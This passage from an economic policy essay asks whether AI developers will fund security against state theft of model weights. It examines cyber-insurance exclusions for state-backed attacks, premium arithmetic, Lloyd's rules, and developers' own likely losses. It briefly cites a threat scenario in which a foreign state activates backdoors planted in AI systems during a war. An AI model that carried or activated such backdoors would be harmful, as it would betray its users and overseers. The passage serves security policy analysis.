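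Size is only part of the reason for the rule. Insurers also depend on their customers' losses being mostly separate, and a state that wants to disrupt another country may hit thousands of companies at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay out up to $10 million, and each customer has a separate 1 per cent chance a year of a ransomware attack that costs the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If instead a state launches an attack once in 100 years that hits all 1,000 customers, the average is still $100 million a year, but the year of the attack costs $10 billion.

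The insurer has to keep money ready for the bad year, and investors want a return on it. If they want 5 per cent, the yearly cost for each policy is:

ransomware: ($100 million + 5% of $200 million) ÷ 1,000 = $110,000

state attack: ($100 million + 5% of $10 billion) ÷ 1,000 = $600,000

State risk costs more than five times as much to insure, although the average loss is the same. Lloyd's rules are similar to this calculation. Patrick Tiernan, its chief of markets, said that syndicates that kept covering the excluded risks in ordinary policies would have to hold more capital. Lloyd's would count the full limit of each policy as exposed unless the syndicate could prove otherwise (Dyson, 2023, S&P Global).

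Tiernan called the change "separation" rather than exclusion. Lloyd's wanted syndicates to price and sell cover for state risk separately from ordinary cyber cover, so that it could measure that risk. While the two were sold together, customers paid a single premium and nobody could say how much of it was for state risk.

The separate products have been slow to arrive and remain small. In May 2025 Markel introduced cover for the indirect effects of war, limited to $5 million per risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2025). Merck's claim was 280 times that limit. In April 2026 Canopius launched a policy that covers state-sponsored attacks during a physical conflict and some outside one (Canopius, 2026). At first it is available only on a limited basis, alongside an ordinary policy that Canopius leads, according to CIR Magazine's *Canopius launches cyber war cover for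 state-backed threats*.

Private insurers may never cover the whole risk. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, a study by the reinsurer and the London School of Economics concluded that extreme cyber losses hitting many companies at once exceed what the private sector can carry. Swiss Re has an interest in this conclusion, since reinsurers would benefit if governments took on the largest losses, but the arithmetic supports it. Naming cyberattacks as a risk in annual filings costs companies nothing, and the study found that 98 per cent of 91 large American companies do so.

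When insurers exclude state attacks, an AI developer may spend either more or less on defending against them. A company that must bear the loss itself has more reason to prevent it. But its insurer has no reason to inspect its defences against these attacks or to offer a lower premium for better ones. Without a premium or a past loss to go by, the company may leave state attacks out of its budget.

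Insurance cover is weakest for the attacks that would hurt the public most. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024) sorts the clauses in use into seven types, only one of which excludes all state-backed attacks. Most of the permitted clauses exclude a peacetime attack only if it seriously impairs a country. A quiet theft of model weights would probably not do that, so the insurer might have to pay for any losses the policy covers. The backdoors in Nevo's scenario, which a foreign state activates in a war, would be excluded.

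Lawyers expect disputes about the cases in between because the wordings are largely untested, according to Simmons & Simmons. An insurer usually has to show that a state was behind an attack, which can take months while the customer's losses grow. In March 2026, an Iran-linked group claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices and other systems at the medical company Stryker, but TechTarget's *Why cyber insurance won't cover the next generation of attacks* reported that nobody had confirmed who was responsible or why.

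### The case that developers will pay for themselves

Those who doubt that spending falls far short can point out that a leading developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because of its models and know-how. On this view, $1 billion greatly understates the developer's own loss. Even Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

The worked example shows how much the figure matters. With a 20 per cent chance of theft, the developer would build the $2 billion facility itself if a theft would cost it more than $10 billion:

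$2 billion ÷ 0.2 = $10 billion

A facility also lasts for years. If it protected the developer's models for five years, with a 20 per cent chance of theft each year, it would prevent one theft on average. Ignoring running costs, the developer would then build it if each theft cost more than $2 billion, which is a plausible loss for a company of that size. The case for government money is much weaker if developers face losses on this scale.

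However, a model doesn't earn money for long. Gertz and Kilcrease note that within a few months of a leading model's release, a better one usually appears, along with a free model of similar ability. Suppose a model brings in $500 million of profit a month for six months, and theft reduces that by a quarter. The developer loses $750 million, which isn't enough to justify the facility. The loss would be larger for a developer whose model speeds up its own research.

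A known theft would give the best evidence of how much a developer itself loses. If a state or a rival took a leading developer's current weights and the developer's sales and market value hardly changed, the loss would have fallen mostly on others. A fall of several billion dollars would support the view that developers will protect themselves. A developer's internal estimate of what a theft would cost, compared with its quotes for SL4 protection, would be nearly as useful. Evaluators with broad access inside the companies could ask for the estimate and publish a range.

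Other evidence could help separate the reasons for underspending. The six signatories of the White House Accord expect common minimum standards by the end of January 2027. If rivalry has held them back, their spending should rise once all six have to meet the same standard. Spending well above the minimum would suggest that they had their own reasons to spend. If large companies began to demand an independent security rating in their contracts and accepted a higher price for it, that would suggest buyers care about security. And if insurers sold enough separate cover against state attacks, their premiums and sales would show what the risk costs and how many companies think the cover is worth buying.
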